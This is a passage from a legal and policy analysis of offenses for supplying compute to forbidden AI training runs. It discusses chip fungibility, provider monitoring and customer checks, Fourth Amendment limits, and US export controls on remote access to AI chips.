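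For reinforcement learning, s may therefore be close to 100 percent for chips taken from a chatbot. But tests of the same system suggest that moving the chatbot frees less than it seems to. When the team replayed a day of real customer traffic on eight chips, the chips used an average of only 18.9 percent of their computing capacity. A developer that can use the other four-fifths can do so without moving its chatbot, so the restricted rental gives it only the fifth that the chatbot was using, plus some convenience.

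Using a mix of chips also matters less here, because producing rollouts depends mainly on how fast a chip can move data to and from its memory, and the chips Li and colleagues compared differ less in that than in arithmetic speed. Their system sends long tasks to the chips with the fastest memory and large batches of short tasks to the cheaper chips, which raised the output of a mixed collection by up to 48 percent. The stage that adjusts the model still needs powerful chips.

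Some training runs are small enough for displacement to matter. The complete Qwen-CUA run took about 61,440 GPU-hours, so the 576,000 hours that the first developer in the table could free would cover nine such runs. Other reinforcement learning takes far more compute. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes four weeks of it on about 10,500 chips. If the chips ran throughout, they used about 7 million GPU-hours, 12 times what the first developer in the table could free.

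Synthetic data is easier still to produce on freed chips. A developer makes it by having one model write training material for another, so each chip or small group of chips can work alone, at any hour, without receiving updates. The strength of the fungibility argument therefore depends on what the underlying ban covers. Freed chatbot chips would often be unsuitable for the forbidden work if the ban applied only to the large initial stage of training, but they would often suit it well if the ban also covered reinforcement learning and the production of training data.

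### What studies of foreign aid have found

No source here measures how much permitted AI work moves when a developer rents restricted chips. Economists have measured something similar in foreign aid. When a donor pays for schools, the government may spend less of its own money on schools and more on something else, such as the army.

Estimates of how much aid frees up a government's own money vary by sector and method. *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu, 1998) found that governments cut their own spending on agriculture, education and energy when they received cheap loans for those purposes, but that loans for transport and communications went entirely to the intended use. *Public financing of health in developing countries* (Lu and colleagues, 2010) estimated that each dollar of health aid to a government reduced the government's own health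 spending by between 43 cents and $1.14. Batniji and Bendavid (2012) reexamined those data and found no significant reduction once they removed outliers and figures on which the official sources conflicted.

*Is Foreign Aid Fungible?* (Van de Sijpe 2013) offers a closer comparison with restricted compute. It separates aid that passes through a government's budget from technical cooperation, such as foreign experts and training, which donors often provide directly. Technical cooperation in health and education displaced little of the government's own spending. A government may not have planned to hire those experts itself, in which case their arrival saves it nothing and B, in the terms used above, is small.

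Aid is an imperfect comparison for compute. A developer can reassign a chip in minutes, whereas a government cannot turn teachers into soldiers overnight. Aid is also a gift, while most compute is for sale. But the studies count against treating full displacement as common sense, as the House committee did when it wrote that outside help frees "an equal sum" for terrorism. Even with money, the amount freed can be anything from nothing to the whole sum.

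Said draws a similar conclusion about terrorism trials. He would require prosecutors to show that humanitarian support for a particular organization actually facilitated violence, at least when the defendant took no part in violence. He notes that the indictment in the Holy Land Foundation case alleged that the charity's donations had freed other funds for attacks, but at trial prosecutors argued instead that the aid had won Hamas popular support.

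That kind of proof might be more practical for compute than for charity. Armed groups rarely keep honest accounts, but a large developer normally has software that records which jobs ran on which chips. If the records show that the chatbot stopped running on 1,000 of the developer's own chips in the week the rental began, and that a large training job started on them, displacement is easy to see. But a developer that expects an investigation could falsify or delete the records, and the provider would usually have no access to them.

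### Whether the law needs the argument

For most compute, Congress could pass a designation-based offense without proving that GPU-hours are fungible. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the government had to meet a demanding standard because the plaintiffs' support consisted of speech. The Supreme Court added that material support "most often does not take the form of speech at all". Renting out chips is ordinary commerce and does not itself express a message. Courts normally uphold economic regulation if Congress could rationally have believed it would serve a legitimate purpose.

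A belief that any compute helps a forbidden developer would probably pass that test, even if the help is often small. Congress could also give reasons unrelated to freed chips. Cutting off all compute pressures a developer to obey the law, and it is easier to prove who a customer was than what its chips were doing. The majority in *Humanitarian Law Project* cited *Regan v. Wald* (1984), which upheld restrictions on travel to Cuba that were meant to reduce the hard currency Cuba could use to support its activities abroad.

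But some of what compute providers supply is speech. An engineer who teaches a customer to keep a large training run stable passes on a specific skill, as the plaintiffs' lessons in international law would have. If a compute offense copied "training" and "expert advice or assistance" from the terrorism statutes, the government would have to meet the stricter standard in such cases, and the fungibility argument would matter again. Drafters could avoid most of the problem by limiting the offense to chips and access to them.

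A developer could also argue that training a model is expressive. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated the creation and distribution of information as speech, and in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. If a model or its answers are speech, the developer creates that speech by training the model, and needs compute to do so as a newspaper needs paper and ink. The Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink in *Minneapolis Star* (1983), largely because it singled out the press and fell on only a few newspapers.

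That argument has some force, but courts have not settled its premise. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. A limit on the size of training runs also differs from a tax on newspapers because it doesn't depend on what the model will say. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court let a state close a bookstore where prostitution took place because the closure targeted conduct unrelated to books.

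If courts regarded training as partly expressive, they would probably apply the intermediate test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a draft-card burning case. The government must show that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A law that cuts off computing services can pass this test. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court considered a statute that forbade American hosting companies and app stores to serve TikTok while a Chinese company controlled it. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, used the intermediate test and upheld the law. They gave weight to the government's judgment about a foreign adversary, but they might not do so in a case against an American developer.

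Under this test, a conduct-based offense would be easier to defend than a designation-based one. It would restrict compute only for the forbidden run, so if the ban on the run is constitutional, a ban on knowingly supplying it probably is too. A designation-based offense would also shut down the chatbot. If the chatbot's answers count as speech, the government would have to explain why preventing the training requires stopping them. The most natural explanation is displacement, which would be plausible for a developer that could move 1,500 of its own chips from customer service to training. It would fail if the developer had no other chips, and the government would then have to rely on the risk of diversion.

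## What can a compute provider know about its customer and the customer's work?

A compute provider can often tell that a customer is training a large model without reading the customer's code or data. But it finds out only after the job has started, and it can't tell from the machines whether the developer has permission. It can more easily learn the customer's name by asking before it supplies anything, though the name may belong to a shell company. A conduct-based offense depends on what the provider knows about the job, while a designation-based offense depends on what it knows about the company behind the name.

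### What the provider's records show

Providers bill customers for the number and type of chips they use and for how long, so they already record these figures. Multiplying them by the speed of the chips gives the most computation the customer could have done. The 1,000 chips in the chatbot example perform about 10^24 operations in a month, so the operator can be sure the developer has not completed a 10^26 run on them in that time. A customer that uses 33,000 such chips for 90 days could complete one. Customers can hardly falsify these records, but they show only what was possible. A customer could use the same chips to train one huge model, train fifty small ones or answer questions from millions of people.

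Other measurements help to separate these cases. Heim and colleagues learned from interviews with cloud firms that providers often log how hard the chips are working and how they communicate, to improve the service. The researchers expect a very large training run to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic among them and little to or from the internet. A chatbot exchanges data with its users all day, and its load varies with when they use it.

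Training a model and using it to answer questions also involve different calculations. To answer a question, a chip passes data forward through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, and an update that makes the changes. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass (Rahman and Tajdari 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*), so it uses more energy. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the update produces a brief dip in the chip's power draw. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results in step, about once a second, which can make the whole building's power use rise and fall.

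Some other signals are less useful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that numerical precision is an unreliable sign of training because developers also train large models at low precision. Checking whether the model's parameters keep changing in memory looks more promising, but the same paper estimates that this method is up to three years from being ready.

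### How accurately software can classify the work

In 2024 Heim and colleagues cited software that identified AI workloads of ten different designs with 95 percent accuracy. They doubted it would do as well in a commercial data center, because the researchers who tested it had run most of the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware. They also thought even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if every error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

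Rahman and Tajdari improved on that figure by using nine readings that NVIDIA chips report, such as temperature, power and memory in use. In tests on nine models of chip, their software told training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It missed 1.1 percent of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other jobs. Its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised jobs, which were of kinds new to the software. The readings are also useless if the customer can tamper with them. Tampering is less of a problem in a cloud, where the provider normally controls the host machine, than in a developer's own data center.

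Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the tampering problem by clamping a current sensor around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200, an advanced AI chip. Their software used five-second recordings to distinguish between training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models that were new to it. One way of disguising training cut detection to between 48 and 88 percent, but an extra test for the dip in power raised it to at least 98 percent. The disguises they tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. However, they tested only one chip.

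A provider can instead start from the customer's own account of its work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the supply current of one H200 during the declared work, then had software flag anything that departed from the recording. The software detected all 188 scored bursts of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. The method needs an honest recording, because with a corrupted one it can miss training without any outward sign of failure. At the same false-alarm rate per chip, an operator with 1,000 chips would get about 82,000 false alarms a month, so it would have to combine readings from many chips before acting on any of them.

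A single power meter for the whole building might be enough to detect a very large training run. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but a full day's readings still revealed at least 87 percent of the runs. In small-scale tests, that disguise also roughly doubled to quadrupled the compute needed for the same result. However, all the power readings came from a simulation in which one job used 90 percent of the computing power, which is more like a building devoted to one developer than a cloud data center with hundreds of customers.

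These accuracy figures can make a warning sound more conclusive than it is. Suppose 1,000 customers say they are running chatbots and ten of them are really training models. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the software would flag all or nearly all of the ten, along with about 30 honest customers, so about three out of four warnings would be wrong. A provider that received a warning would have good reason to ask questions but would not yet know what the customer was doing.

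Even a correct warning shows only that the customer is training something. Most training would presumably remain legal, so the provider would also need to know the size of the run and whether the developer had a permit. A public register would show who has a permit. The size of the run is harder to determine if the developer has spread it across several providers, because each sees only its own part.

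Reinforcement learning trains a model partly by running it to produce rollouts, so software that correctly labeled that step as running a model would miss part of the training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more generally that training and running a model may become harder to tell apart as the two converge. Classification would therefore work best for a ban on the large initial stage of training, which is also the stage where chips freed from running chatbots are least useful.

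### What encryption and contracts hide

Cloud firms have deliberately limited what they can see of their customers' work. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025, Harvard Journal of Law & Technology) describes the arrangements at Amazon, Microsoft and Google. All three encrypt stored data, and customers can choose to make it readable only by themselves. A machine ordinarily has to decrypt data to work on it, but confidential computing does this in an isolated part of the hardware that the cloud firm's staff cannot see into. The contracts add further limits. Amazon, for example, promises not to look at customers' content without their consent unless the law requires it.

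None of this hides the number of chips, the hours or the electricity. A provider may therefore know that a customer is training something very large without knowing the data or the model's purpose. How much that matters depends on how the underlying ban defines a forbidden run. If the ban sets a limit on operations, the provider can tell from its records when a customer has passed it. If the ban covers models with particular abilities, as the Sanders and Casar bill would, a provider could hardly recognize a forbidden run without examining the model.

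Confidential computing might eventually help with this, because the same hardware can let a customer prove one fact about its work, such as which dataset it used, while keeping the rest secret. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet fully validated such methods in commercial use.

Different companies in the supply chain also know different things. A reseller that knows the customer may have no access to the machines, while the firm that runs them can measure the work but may know only the reseller's name. If neither shares what it has learned, a prosecutor may be unable to show that either one knew both who the customer was and what it was doing.

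### Who is behind the account

Providers collect customers' names, billing addresses, card details and the IP addresses they log in from. Heim and colleagues note that customers can fake much of this. A provider can check a name against a list in seconds, but a developer the government had listed would be unlikely to sign up under its own name. It could set up a new company under a foreign holding company and rent the chips through it, and the provider would see a properly registered business with a bank account.

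To see past such a company, the provider has to identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Banks already do this, and for risky customers they may commission intelligence reports. Heim and colleagues think compute providers could use these methods too, because few customers rent enough chips to train the most advanced models. A check costing several thousand dollars would add little to a $1.44 million rental, but it would cost far more than a student pays to rent one chip for an afternoon.

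A provider can identify a customer before the customer uses any compute, which is a great practical advantage. Software that classifies work can do so only after the work has started, and by the time it produces a warning and an engineer investigates, the customer may have finished a good part of the run.

### The 2024 proposal for customer checks

In January 2024 the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* proposed checks of this kind, which would have required American cloud firms to verify the identity of only their foreign customers. The law firm Fenwick's summary, *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, explains that the checks would have extended to anyone who owned at least 25 percent of a customer or exercised substantial control over it. The control test would have been important because five partners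 with 20 percent each would all fall below the ownership threshold.

Resellers would have had to run the same checks. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations*, an American cloud firm would have had 30 days to drop a foreign reseller if the firm knew, or should have known, that the reseller had not fixed problems the firm had identified. That standard is stricter than the knowledge requirement in either material-support offense, because "should have known" covers a firm that was only careless.

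The proposal would also have required a cloud firm to report any transaction with a foreign person that it knew could result in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024) notes that the proposal defined knowledge to include willful blindness. The report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses. But the proposal did not require firms to monitor their customers, and a firm that did not do so would seldom have had anything to report.

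Critics disagreed about whether the identity checks or the monitoring of AI models was worse. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, shared the government's goal but thought the measures would be ineffective, as it explained in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen called the identity checks an important step but wanted the department to delay the monitoring until allied countries adopted matching rules, presumably because foreign developers could otherwise rent from a cloud firm in a country without such rules.

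The proposal appears never to have become a final rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, in a database of AI policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, and FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) shows no matching final rule. The proposal rested on two presidential orders, one from January 2021 about foreign hackers' use of American cloud services and one from October 2023 about AI. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which had called for the training reports. Cloud firms have other reasons to find out who owns their customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises them to reassess their customer checks because of a November 2026 export rule that depends partly on where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters.

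### Why a provider might prefer not to know

Suppose two operators each rent 1,000 chips to a customer that claims to be running a chatbot. The first operator uses classification software, gets a warning and has to choose between giving up $1.44 million a month and risking prosecution. Before it had any customers, the second operator decided on its lawyers' advice not to install the software. If both customers are secretly training forbidden models, the first operator faces much more danger from a conduct-based offense that requires knowledge. The willful blindness doctrine is unlikely to apply to the second.

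A provider can plausibly dismiss a warning from software whose warnings are wrong three times out of four. If later versions are nearly always right, a jury could treat the warning itself as proof of knowledge, so a cautious lawyer would have even more reason to advise against installing them. Encryption can also help a provider avoid knowledge. Confidential computing keeps customers' secrets from the provider, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the wish to protect customers or the wish to avoid knowledge came first.

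A designation-based offense creates a similar but probably weaker incentive not to ask about customers. The provider needs a name for the invoice, and if that name is on a public list, a jury may not believe that the provider didn't notice. But the provider can still avoid asking who owns the customer, or sell through a reseller that doesn't ask either. Both offenses therefore work poorly if liability depends only on what the provider knows.

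### Duties to ask, keep records and report

Congress could address the incentive with a separate rule requiring providers to identify large customers and their owners, obtain a statement of what the chips are for, and compare that statement with the usage data. The second operator would break this rule as soon as it rented out the chips, whatever its customer did with them. Failing to ask is much less serious than knowingly supplying a forbidden run, so a civil fine would usually be a more suitable penalty than prison.

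Heim and colleagues describe a process along these lines. The provider would first identify which of its hardware configurations could efficiently train an advanced model, and check only customers who wanted one of them. It would verify each customer's identity, collect the declaration, run classification software and investigate uncertain results. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, instead of handing over everything they measure.

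The records would help in a criminal trial under either offense. If the customer declared that it would run a chatbot, but the provider's logs showed six weeks of steady, synchronized work with almost no outside traffic, a jury could consider how the provider had interpreted the discrepancy. The records would also help an honest provider, because a false declaration and a record of reasonable checks would be good evidence that the customer had deceived it.

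The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable government searches, complicates a duty to monitor. It does not normally apply to private companies, but Lu explains that a company can become the government's agent if it searches on its behalf. Courts have drawn this line in cases about images of child sexual abuse, which online services must report if they find them but do not have to look for. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court therefore held that Google had acted privately when it scanned a user's files. Lu thinks the 2024 proposal would have been safe for the same reason, since it required firms to report only what they knew.

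So the rule that is safest under the Fourth Amendment also rewards providers for not looking. Congress can probably avoid this problem by choosing carefully what providers must look at. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people have no protected privacy in the phone numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the phone company. Lu expects courts to treat the amount of compute a customer buys the same way. If they do, it hardly matters whether a provider that counts chips and hours is acting for the government.

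The legal status of power readings is less certain, because software can infer from them what the customer is doing. A developer might cite *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which the Court held that police had searched a house by pointing a thermal camera at it. The Court relied heavily on the special protection of the home, so the decision may not help a company that rents machines in someone else's building.

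Lu argues that customers who encrypt their files can reasonably expect the contents to stay private, as they can with the contents of a locked case, though the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption creates no such expectation. A provider might seek consent through its terms of service, but courts disagree about whether customers who click "agree" give up Fourth Amendment protection. Lu also thinks that forcing a cloud firm to write software that breaks its own encryption would violate the First Amendment by compelling speech. Other scholars reply that code that only performs a function is not protected speech. A rule limited to identities, declarations and usage figures would avoid most of these disputes.

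It would still reduce customers' privacy. Copies of passports and bank details attract thieves, and a competitor could infer from a log of a developer's chip use when the developer's next model was likely to appear. The government would also suspect some customers because of a software error. In the earlier example, a provider that reported every warning would send the government the names of about 30 innocent companies. Requiring a person to review each warning first would reduce that number, but the reviewer might need to ask the customer for confidential details.

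Limiting the duties to very large rentals would spare nearly everyone else, but a developer could avoid them by splitting its run evenly among a hundred operators, each of which would see only a hundredth of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises assuming that seemingly unrelated cloud customers may be working together. Finding such a group would require combining many providers' records, including records of smaller customers who had done nothing suspicious. If the government did this, it would have a register of who in the country was renting compute, how much and when.

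## Do current US compute controls turn on the recipient or on the use?

US export controls on compute depend mainly on who receives it. The newest control, in force since November 19, 2026, requires a license for advanced AI chips in foreign data centers that supply a lot of compute to Chinese companies and certain others, almost regardless of how those companies use it. The Commerce Department nevertheless calls it an "end-use control". Two older parts of the same regulations are closer to the two material-support offenses. The Entity List restricts exports to named recipients, and section 744.6 restricts Americans' help with certain weapons and military-intelligence work.

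### What section 744.24 requires

Before the new rule, a Chinese developer that could not legally import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. Letting a customer in China log in to a chip elsewhere was therefore not an export.

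The Bureau of Industry and Security has now largely worked around that opinion by regulating the chips used to provide rented compute. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. A company needs a license to export an advanced chip, send it from one foreign country to another or transfer it within a foreign country if the company has "knowledge" that the chip will go to a data center that provides a significant volume of compute to a covered customer. A customer is covered if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo.

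Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, puts the number of embargoed countries at more than 20, including China, Iran and North Korea. The restriction applies to customers headquartered in those countries, wherever the data center is, although Johnson describes it as a restriction on data centers located there. A Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba is therefore covered even if it rents chips in Singapore. The rule also covers indirect access, so an operator cannot avoid it by renting to a local reseller that it knows is acting for a Chinese developer.

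Because Section 744.24 regulates movements of chips abroad, it does not appear to require a license when a data center in Virginia rents chips to the same Alibaba subsidiary. The data center has not exported the chips, and "transfer (in-country)" in these regulations means a transfer within a foreign country.

### How much compute the threshold allows

A volume of compute is significant if it exceeds 12 million aggregate TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. TPP stands for total processing performance, the export-control measure of a chip's power. It is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and

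12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so roughly 330 of them would reach the threshold. The 1,000 chips in the chatbot example would exceed it if they were H100s.

How much training could 760 H100s do in 90 days? Suppose that the chips run without interruption and that each sustains the 400 trillion operations per second assumed earlier, about 40 percent of an H100's maximum at 16 bits. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

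760 × (4 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 operations.

The answer would be about 1.8 × 10^24 if the chips sustained 30 percent of their maximum, and about 2.9 × 10^24 if they sustained 50 percent. Training with 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 performs twice as fast, could raise the answer further.

That is about 2.4 percent of the 10^26 operations used earlier as an example of a permit threshold, but it is still a useful amount of training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million GPU-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A cluster at the threshold provides about 1.64 million GPU-hours in 90 days, so it would need about five months to do the same work. Ninety days would also be enough for about 26 training runs the size of Qwen-CUA, the computer-operating model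 described earlier.

The bureau wants to restrict computing power that can train or run advanced models, and 760 chips can run such a model for a great many users. The threshold would seem low if the bureau wanted to stop only the very largest training runs.

TPP measures capacity, not total use. A customer that rents 750 H100s for a year uses about 6.6 million GPU-hours and stays under the threshold. A customer that rents 800 for a day uses 19,200 GPU-hours and exceeds it. Under a limit on total operations, like the one in the permit example, the first customer would exceed the limit and the second would not.

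The bureau has tried to stop operators from dividing a large rental among several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator runs two connected sites in Malaysia and rents 500 H100s at each to the same Chinese developer, it has probably crossed the threshold.

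The law is less clear when a customer splits a training run among operators. A developer could rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators and connect them using methods for training across distant sites. The operators have not set up their buildings to work as a unified whole, but the developer has arguably made the buildings work that way for the length of the run. About 42 rentals just below the threshold could together perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, ignoring the efficiency lost by training across so many sites.

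The bureau's explanation also leaves unclear whether operators must add up the compute they supply to all covered customers. It refers in one place to compute for "companies" and in another to compute for "an entity". An operator that rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese firms exceeds the threshold under the first wording but perhaps not under the second.

### Later changes and existing customers

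A data center's customers can change long after it buys its chips. Suppose a Malaysian operator imports 2,000 H100s to serve local banks, and two years later rents 900 of them to a developer from Shanghai. The operator needs a license even though no chips move, because the bureau's regulations define an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use or end user. The new rental can therefore count as a transfer. According to Morrison Foerster, the license requirement applies even if the operator had no part in the original export.

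Operators that provided a significant volume of compute to covered customers before the rule was published have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, to obtain a license. The bureau says those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". That sounds more like a threat to cut off their supply of new chips than a penalty for the continued rental, though an operator that wants to replace its chips every few years would take it seriously.

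The 90-day provision gives customers time to move their work and operators time to find replacements. It also gives a covered customer time to do a good deal of training. On the same assumptions as before, a developer already renting 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations before the deadline. Drafters of a criminal offense for supplying compute would also have to choose between a grace period and an immediate cutoff. A grace period would do more harm if the law were meant to stop a particular training run.

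### The exemption for recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show people. The bureau's reason is that these functions "do not pose the same national security threat".

This is the only exemption from section 744.24 that the bureau's summary describes, and it depends on use. To rely on it, an operator has to know at least roughly what its customer is running. But a chip that trains a recommender system can often train a language model too, and the two jobs may be hard to tell apart from outside because both are training. A customer could also start with one and switch to the other.

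The exemption is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the fungibility argument, in which any compute supplied to a Chinese company helps its most dangerous work. Suppose a Chinese social media company owns 5,000 unrestricted chips in China and uses them all for its recommender system. If it rents an equivalent number of exempt chips in Singapore and moves the system there, it can use its own 5,000 to train an advanced model. The displacement formula given earlier sets the maximum gain, but the actual gain might be smaller because of practical obstacles, such as Chinese limits on sending personal data abroad or the delay in serving recommendations from another country.

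The bureau does not appear to hold that view, because it explains the rule by what covered customers could do with the rented compute itself, such as training models that help with weapons or cyberattacks. This concern about diversion can justify a rule based on the recipient if operators cannot reliably check what recipients do with the compute.

### An end-use control in name

The bureau's "end use" label is defensible as a matter of drafting, because the regulated use of a chip is its use in a data center that supplies covered customers. But that use is defined by the data center's business, and hardly at all by what the customer does.

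Two hypothetical customers that each rent 2,000 H100s in Malaysia show the difference. One, a clothing retailer with a parent company in Hangzhou, uses the chips for a customer-service chatbot. The other, a Singaporean start-up with no foreign parent, is training the largest model it can afford. Only the operator serving the retailer needs a license under section 744.24. That operator would be exempt if the retailer used the chips to recommend shoes instead.

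The start-up still faces some controls. The same rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The license requirement depends on the destination and, through the exemption, on the recipient's nationality, but not on use.

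Unlike section 2339B, section 744.24 does not require an official to make a finding about the retailer. It covers every company based in a country on the embargo list. This avoids the delay and the disputes over evidence involved in listing companies individually, and it makes evasion through a new subsidiary harder. But it also covers companies that nobody suspects of anything, and it would be useless against a domestic developer that had broken a ban on training.

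Under Section 744.24, the recipient determines whether an operator needs a license, but the use can affect whether the bureau grants one, because it reviews applications case by case. An official could approve a license for the retailer's chatbot and refuse one for a military contractor's training run.

### What "knowledge" means in the export rules

The export regulations define knowledge more broadly than criminal law normally does. Knowledge includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will exist. Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or willfully avoided learning others. That awareness is enough under the regulations, whereas willful blindness under *Global-Tech* also requires deliberate steps to avoid confirming the fact.

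The definition also treats "reason to know" as a variant of knowledge. The rest of the definition refers to what the person was aware of, so an honest failure to notice something probably does not count as knowledge, even though "reason to know" can sound like a negligence standard.

An operator might receive an order for 1,000 chips from a month-old Singaporean company that uses a Beijing phone number and wants its invoices sent to an employee of a Chinese developer. Under the bureau's longstanding guidance, exporters should investigate such "red flags" and not "self-blind" by discouraging customers from giving them information. If there are none, they can generally rely on what the customer says unless a particular rule requires more. The new rule does require more, and the bureau expects data centers and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks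 for direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the covered countries.

That demand goes beyond the legal test, which concerns headquarters. A company based in Singapore with a Chinese majority shareholder may be outside section 744.24 if the shareholder is an individual and the company has no parent, but the operator would have to investigate the ownership to know.

This broad kind of knowledge decides whether someone needs a license, but a criminal conviction under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires a willful violation. Courts generally take that to mean that the defendant knew his conduct was unlawful. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, the same as the ordinary maximum under section 2339B. Civil penalties do not require willfulness, so the government can fine an operator that ignored obvious signs that a customer had a Chinese parent company and reserve prosecution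 for one that knew it needed a license and hid the customer.

### The Entity List and section 744.6

The Entity List works more like section 2339B. The bureau adds companies, institutes and individuals that it has reasonable cause to believe are acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. An exporter then needs a license to send them the items specified in their entries, which often include ordinary goods that other buyers can receive without one. The intended use may affect whether the bureau grants a license, but usually not whether the exporter needs one. In January 2025 the bureau listed Zhipu, a Chinese developer of large AI models, saying it had helped modernize China's military through AI research.

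The list had the same gap for compute as the rest of the export regulations. It restricted shipments to Zhipu, but renting Zhipu a chip in another country did not count as a shipment. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the list since 2019, was renting access to Nvidia A100 chips, which it could not buy. A designation-based compute offense would need to cover services expressly, as the material-support statutes do.

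Section 744.6 is closer to section 2339A. It bars "US persons", including American citizens, permanent residents and companies, from supporting certain activities without a license. The activities include developing or producing missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, though in some cases only in particular countries. They also include military-intelligence work for countries such as China and Russia. "Support" includes performing any service that the person knows "may assist or benefit" one of these activities. An American engineer who keeps a cluster in Dubai running for a Chinese military-intelligence agency could violate the section even if every chip in it was made without American technology.

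That wording requires less than section 2339A does, because the supplier must know only that the service may assist the forbidden activity. This resembles the "could or would" test the trial judge used in the *Al-Arian* case. Section 744.6 is also partly recipient-based, because it restricts support for military-intelligence agencies whatever the particular job.

The bureau applied this approach to AI in May 2025. It issued guidance that a license might be required when a foreign cloud firm's chips trained models for companies from China or other embargoed countries, if the supplier knew the models would be used for weapons or military-intelligence purposes. The guidance did not cover most commercial training, and a supplier would rarely have proof of a military purpose. Eighteen months later the bureau adopted section 744.24, which applies without proof of such a purpose. Congress made a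 similar change when it added section 2339B to section 2339A, though the bureau also kept its older rule based on how a service is used.

### Prosecutions and the Remote Access Security Act

The best-known criminal cases over AI chips concern hardware that people shipped or tried to ship. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner had pleaded guilty to offenses involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, which they had exported or tried to export to China and elsewhere using false paperwork. Prosecutors in these cases did not charge anyone simply for renting out access to chips, which is unsurprising because the bureau's published view was that this was not an export.

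*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, sold Chinese firms remote access to American AI chips. Even if it did, before November 2026 prosecutors would probably have needed more than the rental itself, such as evidence that someone had lied to obtain the chips. But export law forbids people to use or service an item they know was exported illegally, so a firm that rented out chips it knew were smuggled could have been guilty even under the old rules.

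The bureau may now take a tougher view of earlier data center projects that gave covered companies remote access. Morrison Foerster reports that the new rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of those projects. A defendant charged over one could cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions, which would make it hard to prove he knew he was breaking the law.

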